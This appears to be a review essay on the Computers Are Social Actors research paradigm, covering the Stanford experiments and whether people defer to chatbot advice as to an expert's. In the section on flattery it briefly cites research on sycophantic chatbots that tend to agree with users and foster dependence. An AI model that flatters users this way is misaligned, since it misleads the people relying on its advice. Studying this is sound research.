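# Computers as Social Actors, and Whether People Treat AI Advice as an Expert's

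## What the claim says and what would count as evidence for it

Computers Are Social Actors (CASA) is a research paradigm in communication and human-computer interaction that Clifford Nass and colleagues developed at Stanford University in the 1990s. Its central claim is that people apply to computers the social rules they use with one another, usually without noticing and even though they know a computer is not a person. For instance, people tend to rate a computer's performance more kindly when that computer asks them than when a second computer does. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) made the broader claim that people respond to media in general, including television and pictures, as they do to real people and places.

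The machines in the early experiments mostly delivered scripted text or speech. Chatbots now compose their own replies, and people ask them about rashes, leases and pensions. Evidence that people were polite to desktop computers in the 1990s does not by itself show that they now take a chatbot's advice as they would a doctor's or a lawyer's. Responding socially to a machine, treating it like a person and deferring to it as an expert are different things, and a study can find evidence of one without the others. One user may thank a chatbot but give its opinion no more weight than a search result. Another may give it the weight of a friend's opinion, and a third may defer to it as a specialist's.

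### The claim itself

Nass and Moon (2000) argue in *Machines and Mindlessness* that people "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers". They take "mindless" as a technical term from the psychologist Ellen Langer. A mindless response is a habit that a cue triggers, without the person considering whether it fits the situation. Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, give the example of ordering a beer at a local bar, where customers follow a script they have used many times. On Nass and Moon's account, a computer that uses language can trigger a script for conversation between people, and users follow it while overlooking the signs that they are not talking to a person.

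A social cue is a feature that people normally meet in other people, such as language, a voice, a name or turn-taking. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, distinguish the cue from the social signal, which is the meaning a perceiver finds in it. For example, a user may see a smile on a screen (the cue) and take it to mean "it is pleased with me" (the signal). The distinction matters for interpreting the experiments because researchers can control only the cues. To give a computer a gender or a personality, they can change its voice or phrasing, but they must then find out how users interpret the change.

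Gambino and colleagues draw two limits on the claim from Nass's own writings. The machine must present enough social cues, so a stapler with glued-on eyes does not qualify. The user must also take the machine to be the source of the message and not merely a channel for someone else's, as an email program is. Gambino and colleagues admit that nobody has established how many cues are enough. This is a real weakness, because a researcher who finds no social response can always say that the cues were too few. Gambino and colleagues also suggest that participants in some unsuccessful studies may have been thinking too carefully to respond mindlessly, which gives researchers a second way to explain away a negative result.

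Researchers still use the claim. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) treats the claim's core assumption as valid, with a possible exception for desktop computers. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, are more cautious because the original experiments typically involved one session with a computer that followed fixed rules, whereas some chatbots now remember their users and adapt to them.

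CASA is a claim about how users treat computers, but the phrase "social actor" has another meaning that is easy to confuse with Nass's. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) applies the phrase to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, in a sociological sense, where a social actor is anything whose behaviour influences the behaviour of others within a social system. Meeting this definition doesn't imply that a model is conscious or that users regard it in any particular way. A language model could meet it by shaping millions of decisions, even if every user treated it as a calculator.

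### What the claim does not say

CASA is not the claim that people believe computers are human. Reeves and Nass defined anthropomorphism as the mistaken belief that inanimate objects are human, called it rare and denied that it explained their results. For their politeness experiments they chose people who used computers every day, many of whom wrote programs. All said afterwards that they would never change an evaluation to be polite to a machine. Later writers use the word more broadly, for attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something nonhuman. Using this broader sense, *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users’ Social Response to Emerging Technologies* distinguishes mindful anthropomorphism, a thoughtful and sincere belief that the object has human characteristics, from mindless anthropomorphism, which involves no such reflection.

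A survey that asks whether chatbots have feelings tests what people believe and provides little evidence for or against CASA. Reeves and Nass went further, arguing that people cannot confirm the media equation even if they want to, because their responses are unconscious. The evidence must therefore come from behaviour, which needs interpreting. In a review of *The Media Equation*, Paul Dourish did not question the results but doubted that they justified the conclusion.

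Mistaken identity plays little part in how people respond to chatbots. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), an experiment on donation decisions, every participant who received advice from a language model knew that it was one, but only 64 percent of those with a human advisor believed that they had been talking to a human.

The claim that people like humanlike machines is not part of CASA either. Many people feel uneasy when a robot looks almost human (the uncanny valley). Lombard and Xu count this unease as a sign of a strong social response, because a machine has to seem somewhat like a person before it can seem like a disturbing one. A study that finds users dislike a chatbot's chatty manner therefore does not refute CASA.

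For advice, the most important distinction is between treating a computer socially and trusting it. People can be polite to a speaker whose advice they ignore, and airline passengers trust an autopilot with their lives without being polite to it. Fabes and colleagues treat research on trust in automation as separate from CASA, with trust depending on what a system does, how it operates and why its makers designed it. Stated trust can also differ from action. In the donation experiment, participants rated the language model as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, yet final donations did not differ between those who had advice from the model, those who had it from a human and those who had none. This is weaker evidence against an effect of trust than it seems, because when advisors suggested an amount, the averages were nearly the same (£36.7 from the model and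 £35.9 from the humans). The more trusted advisor therefore had little chance to move donations to a different level.

### Four ways to take an answer about a mole

Users may take an answer as tool output, as a judgment, or as advice from an expert-like advisor. Tool output is a result that the user takes as a reading or a retrieved fact, as from a calculator or a search engine. A judgment is a conclusion, reached by weighing considerations, about what is likely, right or best to do. An expert-like advisor is a source that people credit with special competence and defer to more than they would to an ordinary person. Two readers can take the same words differently, one as tool output and the other as an expert's judgment.

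Suppose a woman notices that a mole on her arm has darkened. She thinks it is probably nothing, but she describes it to a chatbot and asks whether she should see a doctor. The chatbot replies that a change in colour is a good reason to have it examined soon.

She may treat the reply as a search result. If so, she will want to know where the information came from, look for a hospital's page that agrees, and act on that page. Warmer or more confident wording will not sway her if the facts stay the same. If the reply is useless, she will rephrase the query without feeling that anyone has let her down.

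If she takes it as a layperson's opinion, she will give it some weight, though probably not much. She will worry a little more than before, keep most of her first opinion, and perhaps ask her sister. People routinely discount what others tell them. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that when participants in experiments make a numerical estimate, hear someone else's and then revise their own, they move on average only 30 to 35 percent of the way towards the advice, although going halfway would generally make them more accurate.

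If she takes the chatbot's advice as an expert's opinion, she books the appointment without first examining the reasons, even though she had thought the mole harmless. It would be more telling if the chatbot said the mole was fine and she cancelled an appointment she had already made. There is some evidence that labelling advice as an expert's discourages people from checking it. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026), 285 American adults rated financial advice with the same facts and recommendations but different styles and source labels. When the advice was labelled as AI, readers rated expert-style and AI-style writing differently on both how readable it was and how likely it was to mislead. When it was labelled as an expert's, the ratings differed mostly on readability. Kapadia and colleagues suggest that expert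 labels may invite deference and AI labels scrutiny, though they present this part of their analysis as descriptive only. An older experiment by Promberger and Baron, cited by Logg and colleagues, is closer to the mole example. People who imagined themselves as patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than when it came from a computer.

Finally, she may treat the reply as the output of a machine and assume that machines are accurate, objective and unfeeling, a rule of thumb researchers call the machine heuristic. If so, she should be most willing to rely on the chatbot for tasks that resemble measurement, such as judging whether the mole has grown since last month's photograph, and more doubtful when the answer depends on knowing her. She should also lose confidence in it easily if she sees it make a mistake. In experiments that Logg and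 colleagues describe, participants who saw an algorithm make a mistake turned away from it, but they were more tolerant of mistakes by people.

She may well book the appointment under any of these readings, so a record of many users following a chatbot's health advice cannot show how they regarded it.

### Three comparisons

Researchers can test whether people treat AI advice as an expert's by giving similar groups the same answer about the mole, changing only its source, and comparing how far each group follows it. The sources must include the AI, a tool, a layperson and an expert.

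If people follow an AI's advice no more than they follow a search engine, their reliance gives no reason to explain it by social rules. If they follow it as much as they would a neighbour's advice, they may be treating it as somebody's opinion, but this doesn't show that they treat it as an expert's. Only a comparison with an expert can show that, and only if the expert has more influence than a layperson in the same study. If a doctor has no more influence than a layperson, people could follow the AI as much as the doctor without treating it as an expert. Showing that two sources have equal influence also takes a fairly large study, because a small one can easily miss a real difference.

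Studies usually report such differences as an effect size, written d or g. It expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations, which measure how much individuals vary. An effect size of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds) and let them revise. Participants moved 45 percent of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30 percent when they thought it came from other people, an effect of d = 0.42. The comparison is with laypeople, since the "other people" were participants in an earlier study. Logg and colleagues left experts out because it is unclear how much weight a single expert deserves, so a comparison with a doctor would mix people's reaction to the source with their beliefs about the quality of the advice.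 That is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the word "algorithm", but it means the study cannot settle whether people treat a machine as an expert.

The choice of human turns out to matter a great deal. Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, went through earlier experiments and noticed that those in which people shunned algorithms had generally set them against physicians, financial experts or "a very well qualified person". Those in which people preferred algorithms had generally set them against other participants. Hou and Jung then ran an experiment with six differently described sources, including all three kinds of comparison. Participants made numerical judgments, such as the length of a line, and saw a suggestion that always lay between 6 and 9 points from their own answer. Influence was the share of that distance they moved:

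| Described source | Average influence |
|---|---|
| Group of experts | 0.69 |
| AI | 0.61 |
| Computer | 0.56 |
| Algorithm built from online workers' answers | 0.51 |
| Randomly chosen person | 0.44 |
| Online worker | 0.41 |

The AI ranked between laypeople and experts, but after correction for the number of comparisons, only the experts' lead over the two laypeople was reliable. The AI beat the laypeople in uncorrected tests, and its differences from the experts and from the computer were inconclusive. From the averages and spreads that Hou and Jung report, the gap between the AI and the experts was about a quarter of a standard deviation. With about 43 people per source, the experiment would usually miss a true gap of that size. Participants also never conversed with the AI; they had only its name and a description that credited it with outscoring most earlier participants.

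Kapadia and colleagues compared AI-style advice with advice from an expert and a lay source, an online forum, but did not include a tool. Readers rated expert-style advice above AI-style advice on nine of ten measures, with effects between 0.20 and 0.47. They thought the AI-style advice came from a more knowledgeable source than the forum's (d = 0.19), but they did not trust it more or say they would rely on it more. People can evidently consider a source more knowledgeable than a layperson without being more willing to rely on it. The study measured stated intentions about short written scenarios, and actual financial decisions might differ.

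### Deference without a social response

Even a clear result on all three comparisons would not rule out the possibility that people defer to an AI simply because they think it is accurate. Logg and colleagues observe that most people are more comfortable with a weather forecast from a meteorological model than with one from their neighbours, and people need no social relationship with the model to feel that way. The woman with the mole may also follow the chatbot simply because she thinks it is accurate.

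Hou and Jung's evidence supports this explanation, at least for numerical judgments. They asked participants how competent each source seemed, a quality they call expert power. In all five pairs of sources whose influence differed significantly in uncorrected tests, perceived competence helped to account for the difference. They also cite nine studies by Bigman and Gray on moral decisions by machines. Participants mostly preferred a human decision-maker, but the preference reversed when a medical computer system had a 95 percent success rate and the doctor had 75 percent. The competence ratings need some caution because participants gave them after deciding whether to follow the suggestions, and some may have rated a source as competent because they had just followed its suggestion.

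The two explanations predict different things. If only accuracy matters, learning the chatbot's record should change how far people follow it, but a name or a friendly voice should not, unless it changes how accurate they think the chatbot is. That exception matters because a social cue may increase reliance by making the chatbot seem more accurate. Gambino and colleagues cite an experiment by Gong in which more humanlike figures on a screen seemed more competent and trustworthy. Deference to human experts is also hard to separate from believed accuracy, since people defer to dermatologists largely because they expect them to be right about moles. Evidence for a distinctly social kind of deference would have to show that people rely on the chatbot more than its believed accuracy explains. For example, the woman would follow the chatbot further than a plain symptom checker even though she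 considers the two equally likely to be right.

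## The original Stanford experiments

The experiments behind CASA came out of a Stanford project called Social Responses to Communication Technologies, which Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves led from the university's communication department. Nass had been studying how people respond to computers, and Reeves how they respond to television and film. In a typical result from Reeves's research, described in a Stanford University News Service release, viewers like a person more on a large screen and pay more attention to what the person says, but they remember less of it.

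Nass (1992) presented the main idea in *Computers Are Social Actors*, a seminar talk at Stanford. He reported that people with plenty of computer experience evaluate computers by social rules, such as the rule that praise of others is more valid than praise of oneself. He called this anthropomorphism, a description that Reeves and Nass rejected four years later. Nass, Steuer and Tauber (1994) brought together five experiments in *Computers are social actors*. *The Media Equation* (1996) drew on thirty-five studies of computers, television and pictures, and Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed the work as evidence of mindless behaviour.

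### A recipe for experiments

Reeves and Nass describe their method, with some deliberate exaggeration, as crossing out words. The researcher picks a published finding about how people treat one another, such as that people like to be praised even when they have done nothing to deserve it. She crosses out the person giving the praise and writes in a computer, which produces the prediction that people will like a computer that flatters them. She then makes the same substitution in the original experiment, replacing a human tutor with a computer one, and runs it. If the results match the original study's, she concludes that the rule applies to computers too.

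This gave the group a steady supply of predictions that few people would have made by intuition, and a ready-made test for each. According to Em Griffin, who interviewed both researchers for a communication theory textbook, Nass thought a theorist's job was to push the media equation as hard as possible until it failed.

Participants in these experiments dealt only with computers, and the human side of the comparison came from someone else's earlier study. The experiments could therefore show that a rule works in the same direction for computers as for people, but not that it works as strongly. If people softened their criticism of a computer slightly and their criticism of a person a great deal, the experiment would still count as a success. Dourish objected that the borrowed rules were too broad, and terms such as "flattery" and "expertise" too loosely defined, for anyone to know what followed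 from applying them to machines.

### The politeness experiment

Reeves and Nass introduce the politeness rule with Ed Koch, a mayor of New York who liked to ask people how he was doing. Most people would tell him to his face that he was doing well, but they would be more candid with a newspaper's pollster. Their answers to the pollster would also vary more, because politeness pushes everyone towards the same reply. The Stanford group predicted that answers would likewise be more positive and less varied when a computer asked about its own performance.

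Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, rebuilt the experiment from the group's published scripts and describes the procedure in detail. The experiment began with a tutoring session in which the computer presented 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on the first date. After each fact, participants indicated how much they already knew about it. The experimenter had told them that the computer would choose facts to suit them from a stock of 1,000, but everyone saw the same 20 in the same order. The story was meant to make the session feel like an interaction.

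Participants then took a test of 12 multiple-choice questions, such as what percentage of Americans marry their high school prom date. They wrongly believed that every question had a correct answer. The computer then went through the test item by item and told all of them that they had answered the same eight questions correctly. With each item it also praised its own teaching, saying that it had provided very useful facts and performed extremely well, which made clear what a polite answer would be.

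Finally, participants rated the sessions on about twenty adjectives, including "competent", "fair" and "friendly". Some entered their ratings on the computer that had taught them and others on an identical machine elsewhere. The experimenters had removed most of what might make a computer seem human. It had no face, voice or name, and its text used "this computer" instead of "I".

With ten people in each group, the average rating was 5.6 out of 10 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. Ratings on the same computer also varied less, with an average standard deviation of 2.0 against 2.5. Reeves and Nass describe a version with 22 people and 22 adjectives, and report higher ratings on the same computer for 20 of the adjectives. The test statistic that Heyselaar quotes for the original implies a very large effect, about d = 1.6, but with so few participants the true effect could plausibly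 have been anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.6. Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 participants and found no difference.

The Stanford group ran several variations. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) report two studies of 30 people each, one using text and the other spoken voices. Both included a third group that answered on paper, to check that the result did not depend on some quirk of the second computer. In both studies, participants were kinder when the computer asked about itself than when they answered on paper or on another machine. Reeves and Nass were struck that voices made people no more polite than plain text had, and concluded that people need very little prompting to respond socially. In another experiment, the group changed only the computer's voice, and people gave more positive feedback to a voice that asked about "itself" than to a different voice.

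Reeves and Nass also answer several objections. No participant guessed that the experiment was about politeness, so they were probably not trying to please the experimenters. They were probably not sparing the programmer's feelings either, because those who used two computers assumed that one person had programmed both and should then have been equally kind on either machine. Sundar and Nass later tested the programmer explanation directly in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction* (2000). Reeves and Nass's reply to the suggestion that people were playing make-believe is weaker, because it relies on nobody having admitted to pretending. By their own account these responses are unconscious, so if participants' denials of politeness are unreliable, their denials of make-believe are too.

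Being polite to a tutor is different from deferring to it, but the result gives a reason to distrust some evidence of deference. When users tell a chatbot how helpful it was, politeness could raise the ratings. For the same reason, Reeves and Nass advised companies that test products not to collect opinions of a product using the computer that had just demonstrated it.

### Praise, favours and confidences

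In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) tested the rule about undeserved praise. They had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave one of three kinds of feedback: sincere praise, praise that participants knew was unrelated to their performance, or generic comments. People who received the unrelated praise felt better, thought they had done better and rated the computer more highly than people who received generic comments. Their responses were much like those of people who received sincere praise.

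People can like a computer that flatters them and still distrust what it tells them. In *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers?*, Eun-Ju Lee (2010) found that people were more attracted to a flattering computer than to one that made generic comments, but were also more suspicious of its claims and more likely to dismiss its answers. The suspicion went away when participants had a second task to do at the same time. How flattery affects trust matters more now that people take personal problems to chatbots that tend to agree with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines this use of chatbots.

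The group used favours to measure behaviour as well as opinion. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), participants first used a computer to search the web. A computer then asked them to help with a tedious job, arranging colours in order, supposedly for its own benefit. People gave more help to the computer that had helped them than to a different one. They also worked longer, did the work better and felt happier. Fogg and Nass also found evidence that people retaliated, giving less help to a computer that had served them badly.

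The experiment came out differently in Japan. Nass's lecture slides, *Social Aspects of Human-Technology Interaction*, report that Japanese participants expressed the same attitudes as Americans but worked no harder for the computer that had helped them. Nass suspected that in a culture with a stronger sense of group obligation, people felt they owed the favour to the computer's whole group, which they identified by brand. The researchers therefore ran the experiment again with computers of the same brand and of different brands. Participants returned the favour to a second computer only if it was the same brand as the first. This is an ingenious defence of the theory, and the brand result is hard to explain if people regard computers purely as tools. But it also means that the response depends on culture, which fits poorly with Reeves and Nass's claim that the media equation applies to everyone.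 The slides list "U.S. only" among the media equation's deficiencies.

In *Intimate Exchanges*, Youngme Moon (2000) applied to computers the rule that people confide in those who confide in them. A computer asked participants personal questions. For some participants, it first disclosed something about itself, starting with minor details and gradually becoming more intimate. It might mention that its users rarely needed its full speed, then ask about the participant's biggest disappointment. These participants gave more intimate answers. In a further experiment, participants did a paper puzzle after the interview and then looked at 20 products, either on the computer they had confided in or on a different one. Those who used the same computer felt more attracted to it and said they were more likely to buy the products. Confiding in a machine may therefore make people more receptive to its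 recommendations. But participants only stated an intention to buy, and a friend can have that kind of influence without being an expert.

### Teammates in the desert

The experiment on teammates comes much closer to advice. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, asked 56 undergraduates to imagine being stranded in a desert and to rank 12 items, including a flashlight, a pistol and a quart of water, by importance for survival. Each student then exchanged views with a computer about every item and ranked the items again. The experimenters used a fixed formula to derive the computer's ranking from the student's (an item the student ranked second, for example, came fifth), so every student faced the same amount of disagreement. They also explained that the computer might lack some of the necessary information, so that students would feel free to rely on it as much or as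 little as they liked.

The experiment varied two things that make people feel part of a team: how they were labeled and how they expected to be evaluated. Half the students belonged to the "blue team" with a "blue computer", while the rest were "blue individuals" working with a "green computer". Separately, half the students expected to receive the same evaluation as the computer, and half expected to be evaluated on their own work alone. The table gives the approximate size of each effect in standard deviations, calculated from the test statistics in the paper.

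| Measure | Shared evaluation | Team label |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of being a team | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Similarity to the computer | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Cooperation | 1.41 | 0.04 |
| Openness to influence | 1.01 | 0.04 |
| Quality of the computer's information | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| Friendliness of the information | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Movement towards the computer's ranking | 0.88 | 0.13 |

The last row matters most because it shows what students did with the advice. Students who shared an evaluation with the computer moved their rankings considerably further towards the computer's, although the advice was identical. They also thought the information was better.

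Nass and colleagues conclude that people treat computers as teammates and that the effects are the same as in human teams. This is harder to accept because labeling the computer a teammate had no reliable effect on any measure. In a study by Wilder that they cite, badges and a sign on the door were enough to make people more open to messages from their own group, and Nass and colleagues considered their own label stronger than many used with people. They suggest that a label may work only when it leads people to feel that they depend on each other. Sharing the computer's evaluation did affect students, but it may have worked simply by giving them a practical reason to take the computer's ranking seriously, whether or not it felt like a teammate. The label may still have had some influence, since an experiment of this size could easily miss a moderate effect.

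The group used the desert problem again in an experiment that gave computers personalities. As Griffin describes it, a "dominant" computer named Max gave its advice with certainty ("You should definitely rate the flashlight higher"), while a "submissive" one named Linus made the same point as a tentative question. Stanford students easily recognised the two personalities. Dominant students were more attracted to Max, and submissive students to Linus. If confident wording simply made a computer seem more expert, we might expect both groups to prefer Max. However, the experiment measured attraction, which does not always determine whose advice people follow.

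### A tutor's voice

Nass, Moon and Green (1997) tested whether people apply gender stereotypes to a machine when its voice is the only hint of gender. They had 40 participants learn from a computer that spoke with a recorded male or female voice. It taught a stereotypically male subject (computers and technology) and a stereotypically female one (love and relationships). A second computer, with a different voice, then praised the first computer's teaching.

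Participants found praise more convincing in a male voice. They also rated the female-voiced tutor as more informative than the male-voiced one about love and relationships, and less informative about technology. Afterwards they all said that the voice made no difference and that stereotyping a computer would be ludicrous.

The result on subjects is one of the closest in the original programme to a finding about expertise. Participants credited each voice with knowledge of a particular field, much as people take a legal question to a lawyer and a medical one to a doctor. If they had simply liked one voice more, they would have rated that tutor higher on both subjects. They credited this knowledge based on a cue that was unrelated to the quality of the lesson.

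The voices were recordings, and the experimenters did not disguise this, so participants may have been stereotyping the man or woman who was recorded. Lee, Nass and Brave (2000) addressed this objection by using unmistakably synthetic speech, with a low-pitched "male" voice and a high-pitched "female" one. Participants faced a series of dilemmas, each with two options, and the computer argued for one of them. They accepted the "male" computer's suggestions significantly more often. This experiment measured choices as well as impressions, so it is better evidence that a social cue can change how people respond to advice.

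In both experiments, the voice may have changed how much people thought the computer knew, so neither is clear evidence that people deferred for distinctly social reasons. The experiments also compared one voice with another, so they cannot show whether the favoured tutor had as much authority as a human teacher, or more than a textbook. The sample was small, with 40 people divided among several combinations of voices.

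### The specialist television

The other experiment close to the question of expertise used a television set rather than a computer. It tested whether people would treat the set as a specialist because of a label alone. Nass, Reeves and Leshner published it in 1996 as *Technology and Roles*, though some summaries date it to 2000, probably because Nass and Moon's review from that year describes it.

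Every participant watched a tape of news and a tape of entertainment. According to Griffin, the news tape included stories about business fraud, a wounded police officer and the closing of a military medical centre, and the entertainment tape had scenes from comedies such as *Cheers* and *The Cosby Show*. Half the participants watched both tapes on one television labelled "News and Entertainment Television". The others watched the news on a set labelled "News Television" and the entertainment on another labelled "Entertainment Television".

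People who watched the news on the specialist set rated the stories as more interesting, important, informative and disturbing than people who watched the same stories on the generalist set did. They also found the comedies more relaxing and somewhat funnier on the specialist set, and thought the specialist sets had a clearer picture and better colour.

Nass and Moon explain the result as a premature cognitive commitment, Langer's term for accepting a piece of information on first meeting it and afterwards treating its meaning as settled. On this account, viewers read the word "News" on the set, accept the set as a news specialist and judge what follows accordingly. If they stopped to think, they would realise that a television set does not affect the quality of the programmes it shows.

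Viewers may have had a better reason than this suggests, because "News Television" sounds like the name of a channel, and specialist news channels exist. Reeves and Nass tested this possibility in a second experiment, which supported the idea that people were thinking of networks. They kept their conclusion and took the "media" in the media equation to mean networks in this case. Dourish objected that viewers who expect better news from a specialist network may simply be using what they know about how television companies make and pay for news. He had recently arrived from abroad, and he thought the experiment revealed more about American broadcasting than about how people respond to technology. His explanation works less well for the comedies, because viewers who recognised *Cheers* would have known who broadcast it, and the label on the set could not change how funny the script was.

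People thought the specialist set had a better picture, which suggests another explanation. There is no particular reason to expect better colour from a news specialist, so the label seems to have improved people's impression of the whole set. Such an effect need not be social. People tend to enjoy the same wine more when they think it is expensive, which does not mean they are treating the bottle as a person. The design also leaves room for doubt, because people in the specialist condition watched two sets and the others watched only one. Seeing two sets with contrasting labels may have drawn attention to the categories, which one specialist set would not have done.

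Despite these doubts, the experiment shows that a claim to specialise can make identical material seem more informative, even when the claim is about an object that has no knowledge. Seeming more informative is one part of an expert's authority. However, the experiment measured only how viewers rated what they had watched, not whether it changed what they believed or did.

### Small samples and no human expert

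Most of the experiments described here had between 20 and 60 participants, many of them Stanford students. Reeves and Nass wrote that the media equation held for every group they had tested, including children, business people and technology experts. Chiasson (2004) still considered it an open question whether the findings applied to children, and tested three of the findings in a thesis.

Small samples also make real effects easy to miss. An experiment with 20 people in each of two groups has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.9 standard deviations or larger. For a medium effect of 0.5 standard deviations, the chance is about one in three. A programme of small experiments on medium-sized effects should therefore fail often, even if the theory is correct. Yet Griffin wrote that Reeves and Nass had found no principle of interpersonal communication that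 failed to carry over to media. Either the effects were very large, or the published record is too favourable, because failures went unreported or because small studies tend to be published when chance has exaggerated their results.

Dourish also worried that the laboratory setting could outweigh whatever was social about the computer, because a participant in an experiment is already in a social situation, with an experimenter to satisfy and instructions to follow. This concern applies especially to ratings, which have no consequences for participants. Nass recognised part of the problem, and the lecture slides list "Attitudes vs. behaviors" among the media equation's deficiencies. The desert rankings, the favours and the choice dilemmas are stronger evidence because each recorded something participants did.

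The original experiments also never compared a computer with a doctor, a lawyer or any other human expert, which is the comparison that a claim about expertise most needs. They compared one computer with another, or the same computer under different descriptions. Schechtman and a colleague later compared responses to a computer with responses to a supposed human. All their participants held a typed conversation with a computer that gave scripted replies, but those who believed they were talking to a person in the next room showed many more of the behaviours that people use to establish a relationship. Even in that study, the supposed person was only a conversation partner, with no special knowledge to defer to.

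## Explanations of why people respond socially to machines

The Stanford experiments did not establish why people respond socially to computers. Nass and Moon attribute it to habit, and Reeves and Nass to the way human brains evolved. Other researchers think that people see human qualities in the machine, or that they respond to whoever they think is behind it. The explanation matters for advice because people who follow a chatbot's advice out of habit may stop once they think about what they are doing, while those who follow it because they believe the chatbot understands them may continue.

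### Habit and evolution

In Nass and Moon's account, a cue prompts people to respond socially to a machine, and the response does not require any belief about the machine. Lew and Walther (2023), in *Social Scripts and Expectancy Violations*, list three features that Nass and Moon thought made this response more likely: natural language, a role that people traditionally held, and replies that depend on several earlier inputs. These features bring to mind a script people use with each other, so someone can thank a computer while sincerely denying that computers deserve thanks.

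Chatbots have all three features to a much greater degree than the Stanford computers did, so the account predicts strong social responses to them. For example, people might feel that they owe a chatbot a reason when they turn down its advice. The account also predicts that people will respond this way most when they are tired or busy, and that telling them the chatbot is an AI will make little difference, because they already know.

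Nass and Moon conceded that the mindlessness account "fails to pinpoint precisely when and why mindless behavior will occur". Some reactions also look rather mindful. Fischer and colleagues, whose work Lombard and Xu cite, noticed that some people laughed when a robot greeted them, which somebody returning a greeting out of habit would have no reason to do.

Reeves and Nass argue that the brain never evolved a way to automatically tell a real person from a representation, because for most of human history anything that looked and sounded like a person was one. People therefore accept a machine's face or voice as real at first, and correct themselves only if they make the effort. Lombard and Xu connect this with the need to watch for danger, which may be why movement on a television screen holds viewers' attention even though it can't hurt them.

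If social responses to machines are learned habits, people can unlearn them as they get used to machines, and cultures can differ, as the favours experiment in Japan suggested. Evolved responses should last and appear everywhere. The evolutionary argument works well for faces and voices but less well for text, because writing is only about five thousand years old. The computer in the original politeness experiment used only text. For advice, the argument suggests that people believe a chatbot first and doubt it later, if at all. But they may do the same with a leaflet, so this is no reason to think they defer to chatbots in particular.

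### Seeing human qualities in a machine

Nass and Moon rejected anthropomorphism in its strict sense, a sincere belief that the machine has human characteristics, as an explanation, and *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) still makes the same distinction. In *On Seeing Human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed a theory of when people anthropomorphise anything, including computers, animals and gods. People do it more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to fit (elicited agent knowledge), when they want to understand or predict the thing's behaviour (effectance motivation), and when they want company (sociality motivation).

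Someone whose chatbot suddenly refuses a request may decide that it has taken offence, because that would explain the refusal. Someone who lives alone may find the same chatbot caring. Borges and Gill (2026) point out in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* that the theory does not tie the three factors to particular features of a machine, so chronic loneliness can have the same effect as a humanlike design.

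Language models may set off the first factor just by writing well. *LLMorphism* (2026) argues that until recently, almost all open-ended, meaningful language came from people, so people learned to assume a mind behind fluent and responsive words. They may now make the same assumption about language models. On this account, users then trust what the assumed mind seems to have understood.

If this explanation is right, responses should vary a good deal between users. Lonely people should respond more strongly, and people who know how language models work should respond less, because they have another way to explain the output. It should also matter which human quality a user attributes to the machine. The woman with the mole has a reason to follow a chatbot's advice if she believes it understands her symptoms, but not if she believes only that it has feelings. Experiments on advice have since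 measured separately how much intelligence and how much feeling users attribute to the machine.

The two explanations are also harder to separate than Nass and Moon supposed. In *Anthropomorphism of computers*, Kim and Sundar (2012) asked whether people might attribute human qualities to computers without meaning to. Xu, Chen and Huang (2022) report in *Deep mind in social responses to technologies* that participants denied a website was humanlike, yet credited it with personal qualities on a measure that used words such as "friendly" and "sociable". Kim and Sundar called this mindless anthropomorphism. Xu and colleagues object that people may think carefully before they call a website friendly. They may also mean only that the site is easy to use.

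### Lee's flattery experiments

Eun-Ju Lee, a former doctoral student of Nass's, designed her 2010 experiments on flattery to distinguish between the two explanations. If people respond to flattery because a computer seems human, flattery should work better when the computer is more humanlike. If they respond mindlessly, it should work best on people who think less analytically or who are distracted.

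Lee gave some computers a cartoon character and others only text. The characters made the computer more attractive and trustworthy but did not make its flattery more effective, which counts against the anthropomorphism explanation. People who relied more on intuition responded to flattery more than analytical people did, which fits the mindlessness explanation.

A distracting second task removed people's suspicion of the flattering computer, so it seems that liking the computer took less thought than distrusting it. Lee still considered the evidence for mindlessness inconclusive, because a person who is not very analytical is not necessarily acting mindlessly. Xu and colleagues describe the distraction result as the opposite, with busier participants more suspicious, so it is weak evidence on its own.

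If the doubts do depend on attention, the setting could matter as much as the wording of the advice. Someone who consults a flattering chatbot while cooking and minding a child would be less likely to question it than someone at a desk. The Stanford researchers usually put participants in a quiet room, which would then have made people look more sceptical than they are at home.

In a companion experiment, *How speech type and users’ cognitive style affect social responses to computers* (2010), Lee had people play a trivia game with a computer that spoke in recorded human speech or synthetic speech. The human voice did not strengthen the effect of flattery either, but people rated the human-voiced computer more highly and followed its suggestions more often, though this depended on their thinking style. A theory that explains why people respond to a computer's flattery may therefore not explain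 why they take its advice.

Xu and colleagues instead asked 834 people to judge how much pairs of technologies differed in trustworthiness and in the feeling of communicating with someone. The pairs came from a set of 14 technologies, ranging from hardcover books to smart speakers. Half of the participants first marked which social cues on a list, such as voice and gesture, each technology had, while the others went straight to the comparisons. Xu and colleagues then used each group's answers to draw a map that placed technologies close together if participants had judged them similar.

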